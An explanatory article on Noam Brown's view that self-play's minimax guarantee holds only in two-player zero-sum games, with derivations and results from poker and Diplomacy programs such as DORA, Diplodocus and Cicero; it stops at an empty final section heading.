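# Noam Brown on the limits of self-play outside two-player zero-sum games

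## What Brown argues and how he came to it

Noam Brown is a research scientist at OpenAI who works on reasoning and on systems of interacting AI agents. He became known for programs that play games against people. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he co-created Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017. Pluribus followed in 2019 and beat top professionals at the six-player game. At Meta, he helped build Cicero, a program that negotiates in English with the human players of the board game Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero reached human level in an online league in 2022. By autumn 2023, Brown had moved to OpenAI.

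All of these programs owe much of their strength to self-play, in which a program trains by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Brown argues that self-play works so well in chess, Go and two-player poker because of a mathematical property of two-player games with strictly opposed interests. Games in which players can gain by cooperating lack that property, and he thinks many people who expect self-play to make AI superhuman in general have overlooked this.

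In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In most games this is a fairly weak assurance, since it holds only if everyone else keeps to their equilibrium strategy. It is much stronger in a two-player zero-sum game, because the equilibrium strategies also give each player the best result they can guarantee against any opponent. This is the minimax equilibrium, which poker players call "game theory optimal" play.

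Brown uses rock-paper-scissors as an illustration in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. Somebody who picks each option a third of the time will break even in the long run, whatever the other player does. In poker, an equilibrium player can expect to win. As Brown explained on the podcast No Priors while he was still at Meta, poker is complicated enough that the player's opponents keep making small mistakes, and every mistake costs them money.

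With suitable learning algorithms, self-play in a two-player zero-sum game converges to this unbeatable strategy. Brown thinks that is clearly the strategy one wants in chess and Go, but he is less sure about poker, because a player who notices that an opponent folds too often can bluff more and win more than the equilibrium strategy would. Doing so leaves the player open to exploitation, since the opponent may have been setting a trap. Brown told Latent Space that human experts can identify a stranger's weaknesses within a dozen hands, while the programs of the mid-2010s needed something like 10,000. Developers chose the safe strategy, which was "conveniently" the one that self-play finds.

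### From poker to Diplomacy

Brown came to games from economics. He worked in algorithmic trading, then spent two years at the Federal Reserve. In 2012 he began graduate school, intending to study game theory in a computer science department, where a professor wanted someone to work on poker. In his group's first match against professionals, in 2015, their program Claudico lost to four players over 80,000 hands. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands, according to the slides for *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture (Brown, 2026). (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) Brown noticed that the humans stopped to think in hard spots while Claudico acted immediately. He added a search that worked out a better strategy during the hand, and the resulting program, Libratus, won the rematch in January 2017.

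The team aimed for an equilibrium throughout. Brown told the research company Imbue in February 2023 that people adapt and hunt for weaknesses, so the team wanted a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. This standard is entirely defensive and does not depend on who the opponents are. Brown brought the same way of thinking to his next game.

In 2019, Brown and his team looked for the hardest game they could think of and chose Diplomacy. Other researchers were proposing Hanabi, Werewolf or Settlers of Catan as the next benchmark, but GPT-2 had just appeared and programs had beaten experts at StarCraft II and Dota 2. Brown thought that five people could crack Catan in a year.

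Diplomacy dates from the 1950s. Its inventor saw the First World War as a failure of diplomats and wanted a game that would train better ones. Seven players play England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey and Austria-Hungary on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. Whoever controls a majority of the centers wins. If the remaining players agree to a draw or the game reaches a turn limit, each player's score depends on how many centers they hold.

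A turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. Each player then writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. A unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to another player, and most of the bargaining is about support between players. No rule enforces promises, so a player who has agreed to support a neighbor may attack them instead, and the neighbor learns of it when the orders are read out. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

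Diplomacy, like poker, is zero-sum. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), including Brown, describe the no-press version as a seven-player zero-sum game in *Human Level Performance in No Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. But with seven players, two can both gain while a third loses. Brown compares the situation to *The Hunger Games*, where only one person can win in the end, yet everyone has reason to find partners early on.

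The number of players cannot be the whole explanation either, since Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play and beat professionals. But poker leaves little room for alliances, and Bakhtin and colleagues class it with chess and Go as a purely adversarial game where communication has no value. So the guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games, but self-play may still suit other games if the players have little to gain from one another's help. Brown's shorter statements tend not to distinguish between the games the guarantee covers and the games that suit self-play.

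Brown explained how he changed his mind in the Latent Space interview. He began with "a very game theory approach", treating Diplomacy as "kind of like poker" and expecting that he could compute the equilibrium, play it, and win in practice. This did not work, because a Diplomacy player needs the others' cooperation, and they give it to people whose play they can understand. Brown compares this to sitting down at a table where everybody is speaking French. A newcomer should speak French too, because French and English are equally workable conventions, and each is useful only if the others at the table follow it.

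He had used a similar image on No Priors. He said that a negotiating program trained from scratch without human data may learn to negotiate in "some like gibberish robot language", and that six humans at a table with it will deal with each other and ignore it. He added that the same thing happens even when no words are involved. A program trained only with its copies learns to send support to the territory where a copy would obviously move that turn. Human players have their own idea of what is obvious, so the support goes to the wrong place and they look for a more sensible ally.

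So the team turned to modelling the other players and responding to them. Brown sees this as close to the exploitative poker he had earlier put aside, except that the program adapts to other people's styles in order to work with them. He told Latent Space that if he hadn't moved to language models, his next project would probably have been to return to poker with the Diplomacy techniques.

The turn looks less sudden in the published record than in Brown's account. His group's first Diplomacy program, by Gray and colleagues, did take its search method from poker: regret minimization, which shifts play toward the actions that would have done better in hindsight. But even that first published program combined the search with supervised learning on human games. Brown and his co-authors tested self-play alone afterwards, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). They trained a program with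 no human data and concluded that self-play may settle on equilibria "incompatible with typical human play". Perhaps the poker-like phase came before any paper, or perhaps his 2025 account compresses a gradual change.

Brown also took up Diplomacy himself so that he could tell a bug in the program from a brilliant move. He kept playing after Cicero and won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2025. He told Latent Space that he did not use Cicero during the tournament, but that ideas he picked up from watching it play helped him.

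### The statements in order

Brown's earliest clear statement of this view is from a seminar on 17 September 2021, *Learning to Cooperate and Compete in Diplomacy* (Brown, 2021), where he contrasted purely adversarial games with a real world that mixes cooperation and competition. In the abstract, which he also used for a talk at MIT, he promised results "strongly suggesting" that self-play alone is "incapable of reaching superhuman performance" in no-press Diplomacy. He exempted purely adversarial and purely cooperative games.

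A year later Brown had narrowed the second exemption, counting cooperative games among the problem cases, at least when the partner is a person. On 12 October 2022 he posted a thread on X to announce two papers, including the one by Wu, Lerer and colleagues on a no-press program named Diplodocus. He wrote that self-play alone may play badly with humans in cooperative games "even with *infinite* compute". The two positions are compatible if the first concerned programs that team up with their own copies, since such a team can reach a very high score with habits that no human partner would share. The remark about compute was also new, and it rules out the reply that self-play in Diplomacy merely needed more compute.

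The most careful version appeared that December in the Cicero paper. Bakhtin and colleagues write that "certain" reinforcement learning algorithms will converge through self-play in finite two-player zero-sum games to a policy that is unbeatable in expectation, provided the game is balanced. They give no such guarantee for games where players can gain by cooperating, and a program that learns those games only by playing itself may play badly with people. This is weaker than the 2021 claim, which used the word "incapable", because a method without a guarantee can still succeed, and experiments have to show how often it does. The claim also covers only play with humans, so it leaves open what self-play can do for programs that only play other programs.

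Brown still saw a use for self-play. Cicero used it, with a penalty for straying too far from human behavior, and he explained on No Priors that imitation alone would not have been enough because most of the people in the data were fairly weak players. According to the biography for a talk at Stanford in autumn 2023, after his move to OpenAI, he was investigating "multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models". The biography for another Stanford talk, in 2025, still listed self-play among his specialties.

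He lectured on the subject at the Cooperative AI Summer School in 2023 and again in 2024. Class Central's entry for the first lecture, *Learning to Cooperate and Compete via Self Play*, describes it as covering cooperation, competition and imperfect-information games. Its entry for the second, *Self-Play in Artificial Intelligence*, lists a length of 56 minutes. The entries show that he kept teaching the topic between Cicero and the 2025 interviews, but they describe only subjects and credentials, so they are not evidence that he added to his argument.

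Brown widened the claim in his Latent Space interview, published on 19 June 2025. Until then he had mostly talked about programs that fail to cooperate with people. Asked whether self-play would take language models past human ability, as it had done for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, he replied that outside two-player zero-sum games the minimax strategy is "not a useful policy anymore", and that the hard part becomes deciding what to optimize. This problem can arise without a human partner, for instance when one model sets mathematics problems for another. Brown first said that the AlphaGo analogy breaks down, then corrected himself, saying that it does not necessarily break down but that self-play will not be as easy as it was in Go. Asked what the new objective should be, he said it was a good question that a lot of people were thinking about.

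In the same interview, Brown describes another change of mind. For a long time he assumed that a program must model other agents explicitly, as Cicero did. He now thinks that large enough models develop an understanding of other agents' motives on their own. He still holds that a program must adapt to the other players, but he no longer believes that engineers need to build a separate component for it.

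Brown addressed the question of the objective in a guest lecture at Berkeley, "Multi-Agent AI", on 20 October 2025. This account relies only on what two people who followed the course wrote down, so the wording may not be Brown's. According to the notes in *Multi-Agent AI* (2025), which are marked as incomplete, he said that people's intuitions about self-play are "basically overfit" to chess and Go. By solving a game, researchers usually mean computing a minimax equilibrium, and he called this a strong assumption about what anybody wants. The goal may instead be a population best response, the strategy that scores best on average against a given population of players.

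According to the second account, by erinjerri in *UC Berkeley Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Brown asks who the population is. Self-play supplies all the data one needs if the population consists of copies of the program, but one may need data about humans if it consists of humans and performance with them is what matters. Put this way, the argument covers poker as well as Diplomacy, because an equilibrium player at a table of weak amateurs never loses in the long run but earns less than someone who has studied those amateurs.

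In a 2026 interview with Francois Chaubard, published in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that learning from scratch without human data was the dominant paradigm in reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2021, after AlphaZero had dropped AlphaGo's human games and become stronger. He considers a return to it possible in theory but not the right path for the foreseeable future. His example was StarCraft, where trying to do without human data "didn't work out very well". One-on-one StarCraft is a two-player zero-sum game, so conventions and missing guarantees cannot explain the poor result. Brown said that the approach might have worked with a big enough network and long enough training, but nobody could afford that. This gives him a second reason for wanting human data, though more computing power could in principle remove it.

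## Why the guarantee holds for two opponents and fails beyond them

### The minimax theorem

Brown's guarantee rests on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take two players, Ann and Ben, and write u(p, q) for the amount Ann wins on average when she uses strategy p and Ben uses strategy q. Ben loses the same amount. Strategies may be mixed, which means that a player gives each action a probability and lets chance pick. For any such game with finitely many actions, von Neumann showed that

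max over p of (min over q of u(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of u(p, q)) = v

On the left, Ann commits to a strategy first and Ben picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right, Ben commits first. Going second is an advantage in rock-paper-scissors if the first player has to name a single throw, but the advantage disappears once players can randomize their moves. Ann then has a strategy that wins her at least v on average whatever Ben does, and Ben has one that limits her to at most v on average. Game theorists call v the value of the game.

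In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 because every throw wins, loses and draws a third of the time each against uniform random play. The guarantee holds even if Ben knows Ann's probabilities, as long as he doesn't know how the random draws come out. Brown marks this assumption as critical in the slides on his thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*.

Some games favor one side, and then v is not 0. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in the paper on Pluribus, therefore say that an equilibrium player cannot lose on average provided that the rules favor neither side or the players alternate sides.

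A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but it makes no difference which one a player has found. Suppose that (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both equilibria. Ann cannot improve on p against q, so u(p, q) ≥ u(p′, q). Ben cannot improve on q′ against p′, so u(p′, q) ≥ u(p′, q′). The first equilibrium is therefore worth at least as much to Ann as the second. The same argument with the two exchanged gives the reverse, so both are worth v, and so is the pair (p′, q). That pair is also an equilibrium, since neither player can do better than v against the other's strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes the set of equilibria as every pairing of a good strategy for one player with a good strategy for the other. A program can therefore train alone, whichever equilibrium its future opponent has learned.

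### How self-play finds the equilibrium

The theorem establishes that a safe strategy exists. Explaining why self-play finds it requires the idea of regret. After T games against Ben, Ann's average regret is how much more she would have won per game by using the best single strategy in all of them, if Ben had played exactly as he did. A no-regret learner is any learning rule that drives average regret toward zero against every opponent.

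Regret matching is a simple learning method. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than its actual play. It then picks among the actions with positive totals, with probability proportional to those totals. Counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind Libratus and Pluribus, does this at every decision point of a long game.

Suppose two such learners play each other, and each player's average regret is at most ε. Let ū be Ann's average winnings over the T games, and let p̄ and q̄ be the two players' average strategies.

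1. Facing each of Ben's strategies in turn earns a fixed strategy the same, on average, as facing q̄ every time. Ann's best fixed strategy would therefore have earned max over p of u(p, q̄). Her regret is at most ε, so max over p of u(p, q̄) ≤ ū + ε.
2. Ben wants u to be small. By the same reasoning, min over q of u(p̄, q) ≥ ū − ε.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first removes ū and leaves max over p of u(p, q̄) − min over q of u(p̄, q) ≤ 2ε.

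The payoff when the two average strategies play each other, u(p̄, q̄), lies between the two quantities in the last line. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching strategies, which makes the pair a 2ε-equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) already presents this result as well known. The same bound also gives the defensive guarantee. Since max over p of u(p, q̄) is at least v, Ann's average strategy wins at least v − 2ε against any opponent, including those absent from training.

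The proof requires the game to be zero-sum in step 3, where ū cancels only because Ann's winnings are Ben's losses. It requires two players in step 1, where the average strategy of Ann's single opponent sums up everything she faced. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) states that in other games, no-regret learners still approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. This pattern can include coordination between the players, which is lost when each player's strategy is averaged separately.

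### A third player

Three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. The payoffs always sum to zero. When two of the players toss fair coins, the third gains 1 half the time, loses 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise breaks even, whichever side they choose. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to toss fair coins, and each player's expected payoff is 0.

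Suppose the other two players always choose heads. A player who keeps choosing by coin toss gets tails half the time and loses 2 each time, an average loss of 1 per round. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, random play here does not protect a player from every opponent.

No other strategy does better in the worst case. If a player chooses heads with probability x, that player loses an average of 2x per round when both opponents choose tails and 2(1 − x) when both choose heads. The larger of these losses is always at least 1, so the best result a player can guarantee is an average loss of 1, even though the equilibrium payoff is 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best payoff a player can guarantee always equals the equilibrium payoff.

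A player who tosses a coin can lose even if the other two haven't conspired. "Everyone always chooses heads" is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switches to tails loses 2. Three separate training runs might produce two programs that always choose heads and one that tosses a coin. Each program's strategy belongs to an equilibrium in which every player's expected payoff is 0, but the coin-tosser loses steadily against the other two. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the problem. Players pick points on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. In equilibrium they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements, so players who each work out an equilibrium independently will probably end up unevenly spaced.

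Computing an equilibrium is also harder. Brown and Sandholm point out that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for doing so in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, since any two-player game becomes one if you add a dummy player whose payoff makes the total zero. Even if one could compute an equilibrium, it "might not make sense to play", according to Brown's thesis slides.

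Some of the theory still holds outside two-player zero-sum games. In every finite game, counterfactual regret minimization performs as well on average as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and it eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. This may partly explain why the same algorithms could produce a program as strong as Pluribus without the guarantee.

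### A shared interest

The guarantee can also fail with two players if they want the same thing. For example, say each player picks convention A or B, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In self-play, whichever convention the program picks more often early on becomes the better reply to its own copy, so training strengthens it. One run can end with A and another with B, and each program scores 1 with its copy.

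The programs are then paired with people, who choose A 90% of the time. The program that learned A scores 0.9, and the one that learned B scores 0.1. More computing power would only make the second program choose B more reliably. The rules treat A and B identically, so a program cannot calculate from the rules which one people use. Brown made this point in his 2022 remark about "infinite compute".

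The no-regret argument fails here as well. Suppose two learners both choose A in two games out of three and both choose B in the third. Both score 1 every time, and neither has any regret, because a player who had always chosen A would have scored only 2/3. But each player's average strategy is to choose A with probability 2/3. Two players who draw independently from those averages match only 5/9 of the time, and either could raise that to 2/3 by always choosing A, so the averages are not an equilibrium.

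In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) produced the effect in a traffic simulation where ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals. Agents from separate training runs learned to keep to opposite sides of the road. They did well with their training partners and worse with agents that had learned the other side.

To fix this, they added a second term to the training objective that rewarded an agent for giving high probability to a few observed actions of the group it would join. The agents then learned which side of the road to use and scored almost as well as agents that had trained together from the start. Imitating the same few observations without self-play did not work. In a stag hunt, a game where players must take a risk together to win a larger prize, the method also found conventions that self-play alone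 very rarely reached.

This suggests that a small amount of human data can be useful if the program can learn the skill through self-play and needs the data only to select the convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume, however, that the group already plays a stable equilibrium. People who use A 90% of the time do not quite meet that assumption, since each would do better by always using A.

### Playing safe or playing the field

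Brown's other complaint about minimax play is that it doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes, even where the guarantee holds. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Uniform random play earns nothing on average against this player. Always throwing paper earns an average of a quarter of a point per round, but it loses every round if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Brown described a version of this trap to Latent Space, in which one player throws paper five times in a row, then throws rock just as the other switches to scissors.

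A minimax player can do better in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, because poker has moves that are simply bad. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw that lost to the other three, a random mix of the original three would win whenever an opponent used it. A minimax poker program gains from mistakes in the same way, but it does not change its play to gain more, even against somebody who folds too often.

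In principle, a program could start with the equilibrium strategy and move away from it as it learns about the opponent. Brown and Sandholm note that only certain restricted methods do this without letting the opponent exploit the program in turn. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents. Brown said in 2025 that poker programs still mostly stick to strategies computed in advance and that the methods for making them adapt are "not very principled".

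A minimax strategy maximizes the minimum of u(p, q) over every possible opponent q, while a population best response maximizes the average of u(p, q) over opponents drawn from a particular population. In the convention game, the minimax strategy is to toss a coin between A and B, which guarantees 0.5 with any partner. With people who use A 90% of the time, tossing a coin still scores 0.5, while the population best response, always choosing A, scores 0.9.

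In the convention game, the minimax strategy is too cautious, and self-play also fails to find it. Self-play finds A or B instead, and with B it does worse than the coin-tosser. Brown tends to treat these two problems as one when he says that self-play converges to the minimax strategy and that this strategy is no longer useful outside two-player zero-sum games.

A best response to a population may adapt during play. Suppose half the population always throws rock and the other half scissors. The best fixed reply is rock, which earns half a point per round on average. A player who watches the first throw knows which type the opponent is and wins every round after that.

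One can compute a minimax strategy from the rules alone, but a best response to a population requires knowing roughly how common each type of player is. It also requires either records of how these players act in the situations the program will face or a chance to play against them. Old records may be inadequate if the program makes moves that people have never had to answer. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) defend minimax guarantees because finding out the distribution of opponents may be impractical or impossible, and there may be no such distribution. That is a reasonable position for a program that will face unknown adversaries, but it is less persuasive when the program's future partners are people, whose habits one can observe.

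### Limits with only two opponents

Self-play can also fail in two-player zero-sum games. The simplest version trains a program to beat its latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the program plays rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next returns to rock. The program keeps changing but never improves, because every version loses each round to the right reply. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call games with such loops non-transitive.

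An old remedy is fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep rotating through the throws, but the frequency of each throw approaches one third. The derivation above also concerned the averages p̄ and q̄, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the last version that training produces. A program can play the average strategy by picking one of its past versions at random before each game and using it for the whole game. This is awkward with large neural networks, and Rudolph and colleagues count it among the drawbacks of these methods.

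Convergence can also be very slow. Brown's slides give the example of one choice between rewards of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. A regret learner starts by trying all three equally and averages about −333,333. Compared with that average, the actions worth 0 and 1 look almost equally good, and a widely used variant of counterfactual regret minimization needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the 1. Giving later iterations more weight cuts this to 970.

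Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in fictitious play the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t steps, so that four times as many steps would halve it. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, prove that no fixed power of t bounds the rate for every game. In one of their games, with 76 actions per player, halving the distance takes about 256 times as many steps. They built these games to be slow, and experiments had long suggested that the conjectured rate was typical, so the result describes the worst case rather than what a developer should expect.

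Moon found a different irregularity in games where a player has a range of equilibrium strategies. Suppose Ann chooses between two rows and Ben among three columns, and the columns pay Ann (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4). Any strategy that picks the first row between 25% and 75% of the time guarantees her the game's value of 1/4. Moon proves that when a player's equilibria form such a range and all use every action, fictitious play that starts outside the range approaches it but never settles on one point in it. This does Ann little harm, since all her equilibria are equally good, but a developer who waits for the strategy to stop changing before ending training could wait indefinitely.

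The cycling may be easier to control in practice than in theory. Because of the cycling, researchers spent about a decade building specialized algorithms for games with hidden information, many based on fictitious play or regret minimization. Rudolph and colleagues compared four of these with three generic policy-gradient methods, which just make actions more likely when they lead to better results. The comparison covered 7,000 training runs on five two-player games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

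Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability, the average winnings of a worst-case opponent playing half the games from each side. The two sides can be very unequal. In the 3-by-3 hidden version of Hex, the first player wins every game under equilibrium play. The specialized methods failed to outperform the generic ones, and the researchers suspect that earlier studies had tuned the generic methods badly. The generic methods already limit the size of each update and reward some randomness in play. Both features counteract cycling, though the games seem to require more randomness than usual. The finding supports simple self-play, but only in two-player zero-sum games.

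The amount of computing that self-play requires can matter even when the theory is favorable, as in one-on-one StarCraft. Self-play helped produce strong programs for that game, but Brown told Francois Chaubard, in the 2026 interview that The Transcript Desk published, that learning without human data had gone poorly. Chaubard suggested that the action space was the reason, and Brown answered, "I think so." According to the lecture notes in *AlphaStar Revisited* (2025), a StarCraft player has about 10^26 possible actions, compared with 361 in Go. A program that begins with random moves will rarely find a good one among so many, but it can learn good moves from human games.

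The number of actions probably doesn't fully explain the failure. Diplomacy has more than 10^20 possible actions per turn, yet in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* Brown and his co-authors trained a program to play it without human games, using a network that learned to generate a manageable set of candidate actions. Learning from scratch in a huge action space takes a lot of computation. A better search method can reduce that computation, but it would not reveal which convention a program's human partners use.

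## What experiments in Diplomacy and other games found

### DORA with two players and with seven

The closest thing to a controlled test of Brown's argument is DORA, a program that he and his co-authors trained to play Diplomacy without data from human games. They used nearly the same method for two versions of the game. One pits France against Austria on the full map, which makes it two-player zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee applies. The other is the seven-player no-press game, which has no such guarantee.

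DORA has a value network, which estimates each player's final score from a given position, and a proposal network, which proposes actions. On each turn of a training game, the program takes the 50 most likely proposals for every player and treats the turn as a small game. It approximates an equilibrium by regret matching, using the value network to evaluate the positions that could follow. The players mostly choose their actions from that equilibrium. Training then moves the value network's estimates toward the equilibrium's value and the proposal network's proposals toward the equilibrium's strategies.

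A list of fifty proposed actions can easily leave out the one that matters. In a game against a person, only two Austrian actions could dislodge a certain French army, and a random draw would produce one of them about once in a million tries. Human players spotted them quickly. DORA therefore also varies the actions it already favors by giving new orders to the units around one spot on the map. If the best variant clearly improves on the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the list.

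For the two-player version, the team invited five leading players, including the top-ranked player on the website webDiplomacy, and let them practice against DORA beforehand. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, DORA won all 13 games it played as Austria. It scored 73% in 13 games as France, a side that often wins only about a third of games between equally strong programs. After a correction for luck in DORA's random choices, its overall score was 78%.

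Even so, DORA had not learned an unbeatable strategy. The team trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won about 90% of its games against DORA. The guarantee is that self-play will reach an unbeatable strategy with enough training, but a program can surpass the best humans long before then.

In the seven-player game, the team placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. A player's score is its supply center count squared, divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts, so equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%. The main opponent was SearchBot, the group's 2020 program, which relies on human games. The team also tested a "human-start" variant, which began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play.

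| Lone program | Its six opponents | Lone program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start variant | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start variant | 0.5% |
| Human-start variant | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start variant | 2.2% |

DORA did better against DipNet, an older program trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). One DORA playing against six copies of DipNet scored 22.8%.

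Weak play by DORA wouldn't explain these scores, because a lone SearchBot should do well against six weak players, and it scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. The best evidence for conventions is that a lone copy from either DORA run did badly among copies from the other, even though both runs used the same method and no human games. A support order has to match the supported move exactly, so programs with different conventions fail to help each other.

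The team called the results "consistent with" an equilibrium very different from the human one and wrote only that self-play from scratch "may be insufficient" for superhuman play. The comparison between the two versions was imperfect. Seven-player games last four to five times as long, so to save computation the team used a smaller network and added a first stage of training without the search for new actions. In a preliminary experiment, adding that search late in training raised the score against SearchBot from 3.5% to 8.0%. Some of DORA's shortfall may therefore come from too little training.

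But the human-start variant's score against SearchBot fell with more training, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. This is what one would expect if self-play was moving it away from human conventions.

It remains unclear whether the seven-player DORA reached an equilibrium. The team reports exploiter programs only for the two-player version, and even that version was far from equilibrium. A program trained separately could score poorly against programs that trained together, even if their strategies are still changing. Its score alone therefore can't show whether the others had settled on an unfamiliar convention or had never settled on a strategy.

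### Keeping a program close to human play

SearchBot had already done well with people. Gray and his co-authors trained its networks to imitate players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, it ran regret matching over a limited set of likely actions, assuming that everyone would play like the imitation model afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, its average score was 26.6%, nearly twice the human average. It ranked 17th of 901 players, according to *Human Level Performance in No Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot and DORA both search for an equilibrium on each turn, so the search method from poker can't by itself explain DORA's trouble. The larger difference is that SearchBot learned to propose actions and evaluate positions from human games.

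Imitation without search tends to produce weak players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point to a chess program that learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 and appears to play below their level in most types of game. Their remedy was to let a program look for better moves but charge it for departing from human habits. If Q(a) is the value of move a, τ(a) the probability that a person would choose it, and π(a) the probability that the program will, the program picks π to maximize

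sum over a of π(a) × Q(a) − λ × [sum over a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a))]

The first sum is the expected value of the program's play. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the program chooses each move exactly as often as people do, and grows as the program favors moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best π is the one where shifting a little probability from any move to any other gains nothing. This means that Q(a) − λ × ln(π(a)/τ(a)) is the same for every move, and rearranging gives

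π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people play one move 90% of the time and a better move 10% of the time, and the moves have values of 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the common move has weight 0.9 and the better move has weight 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, so the program plays the better move about 23% of the time. At λ = 0.2, the better move's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵, or about 14.8, and the program plays it 94% of the time.

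If both moves had the same value, the program would keep to the human 90–10 split at every λ. The formula therefore lets a program depart from human play when it finds a better move and follow human play when the choice is arbitrary, as it is with conventions. In a real game, a move's value depends on what the others do, so the planner repeats the calculation for every player until the predictions settle.

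The penalty weakens play less than one might expect. In chess, Jacob and colleagues used a form of search that has nearly the same effect as the penalty, and it raised the accuracy of predicting moves by players rated 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In chess and Go, some settings won over 90% of games against the imitation model and predicted human moves better than it did. In no-press Diplomacy, their planner predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

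### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built Diplodocus by replacing regret matching with this planner in DORA's training method. Diplodocus predicts the other players using a mixture of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, which allows for people who stick to familiar moves and people who calculate more. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves at λ = 0.0001. By the formula, a gain of one percentage point in expected score then outweighs almost any human habit, so Diplodocus hardly imitates people in its own play. Human games mainly shape its predictions of other players, which makes it close to a population best response.

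The team then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Four programs played 50 games each, and every game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games by Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength. A program trained as a best response to plain imitation of human players averaged 23% and came sixth. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd.

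Each of these averages has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to place Diplodocus above the best humans or clearly above the best-response program. The 14-point gap between the better version of Diplodocus and DORA is less likely to be due to luck. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

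DORA's 13% is low for a program whose two-player version beat the best humans, and the Cicero paper by Bakhtin and colleagues describes such play with people as poor. But the scores in each game add up to 100%, so the six people at DORA's tables averaged 14.5%, and DORA, which had never seen a human game, played at about the level of an average participant. Whether this counts as failure depends on the standard. The tournament tested how well a program does among people, and no outside program scored more than a few percent when playing against copies of DORA. The result supports Brown's later wording, that self-play alone may do badly with humans, more than it supports a claim that self-play produces weak players.

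Cicero used the same kind of planning for Diplomacy with messages. It also needed human data for the language, so the team trained its dialogue model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games. Messages sent during a game also change Cicero's model of human play. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, Cicero assigns the withdrawal a higher probability, but its planner still accounts for what England would gain by breaking the promise.

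From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results are good evidence that the whole combination works with people, but they don't show how much the human-play penalty contributed, because the team had no self-play-only program in the league for comparison.

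### Cooking and card games

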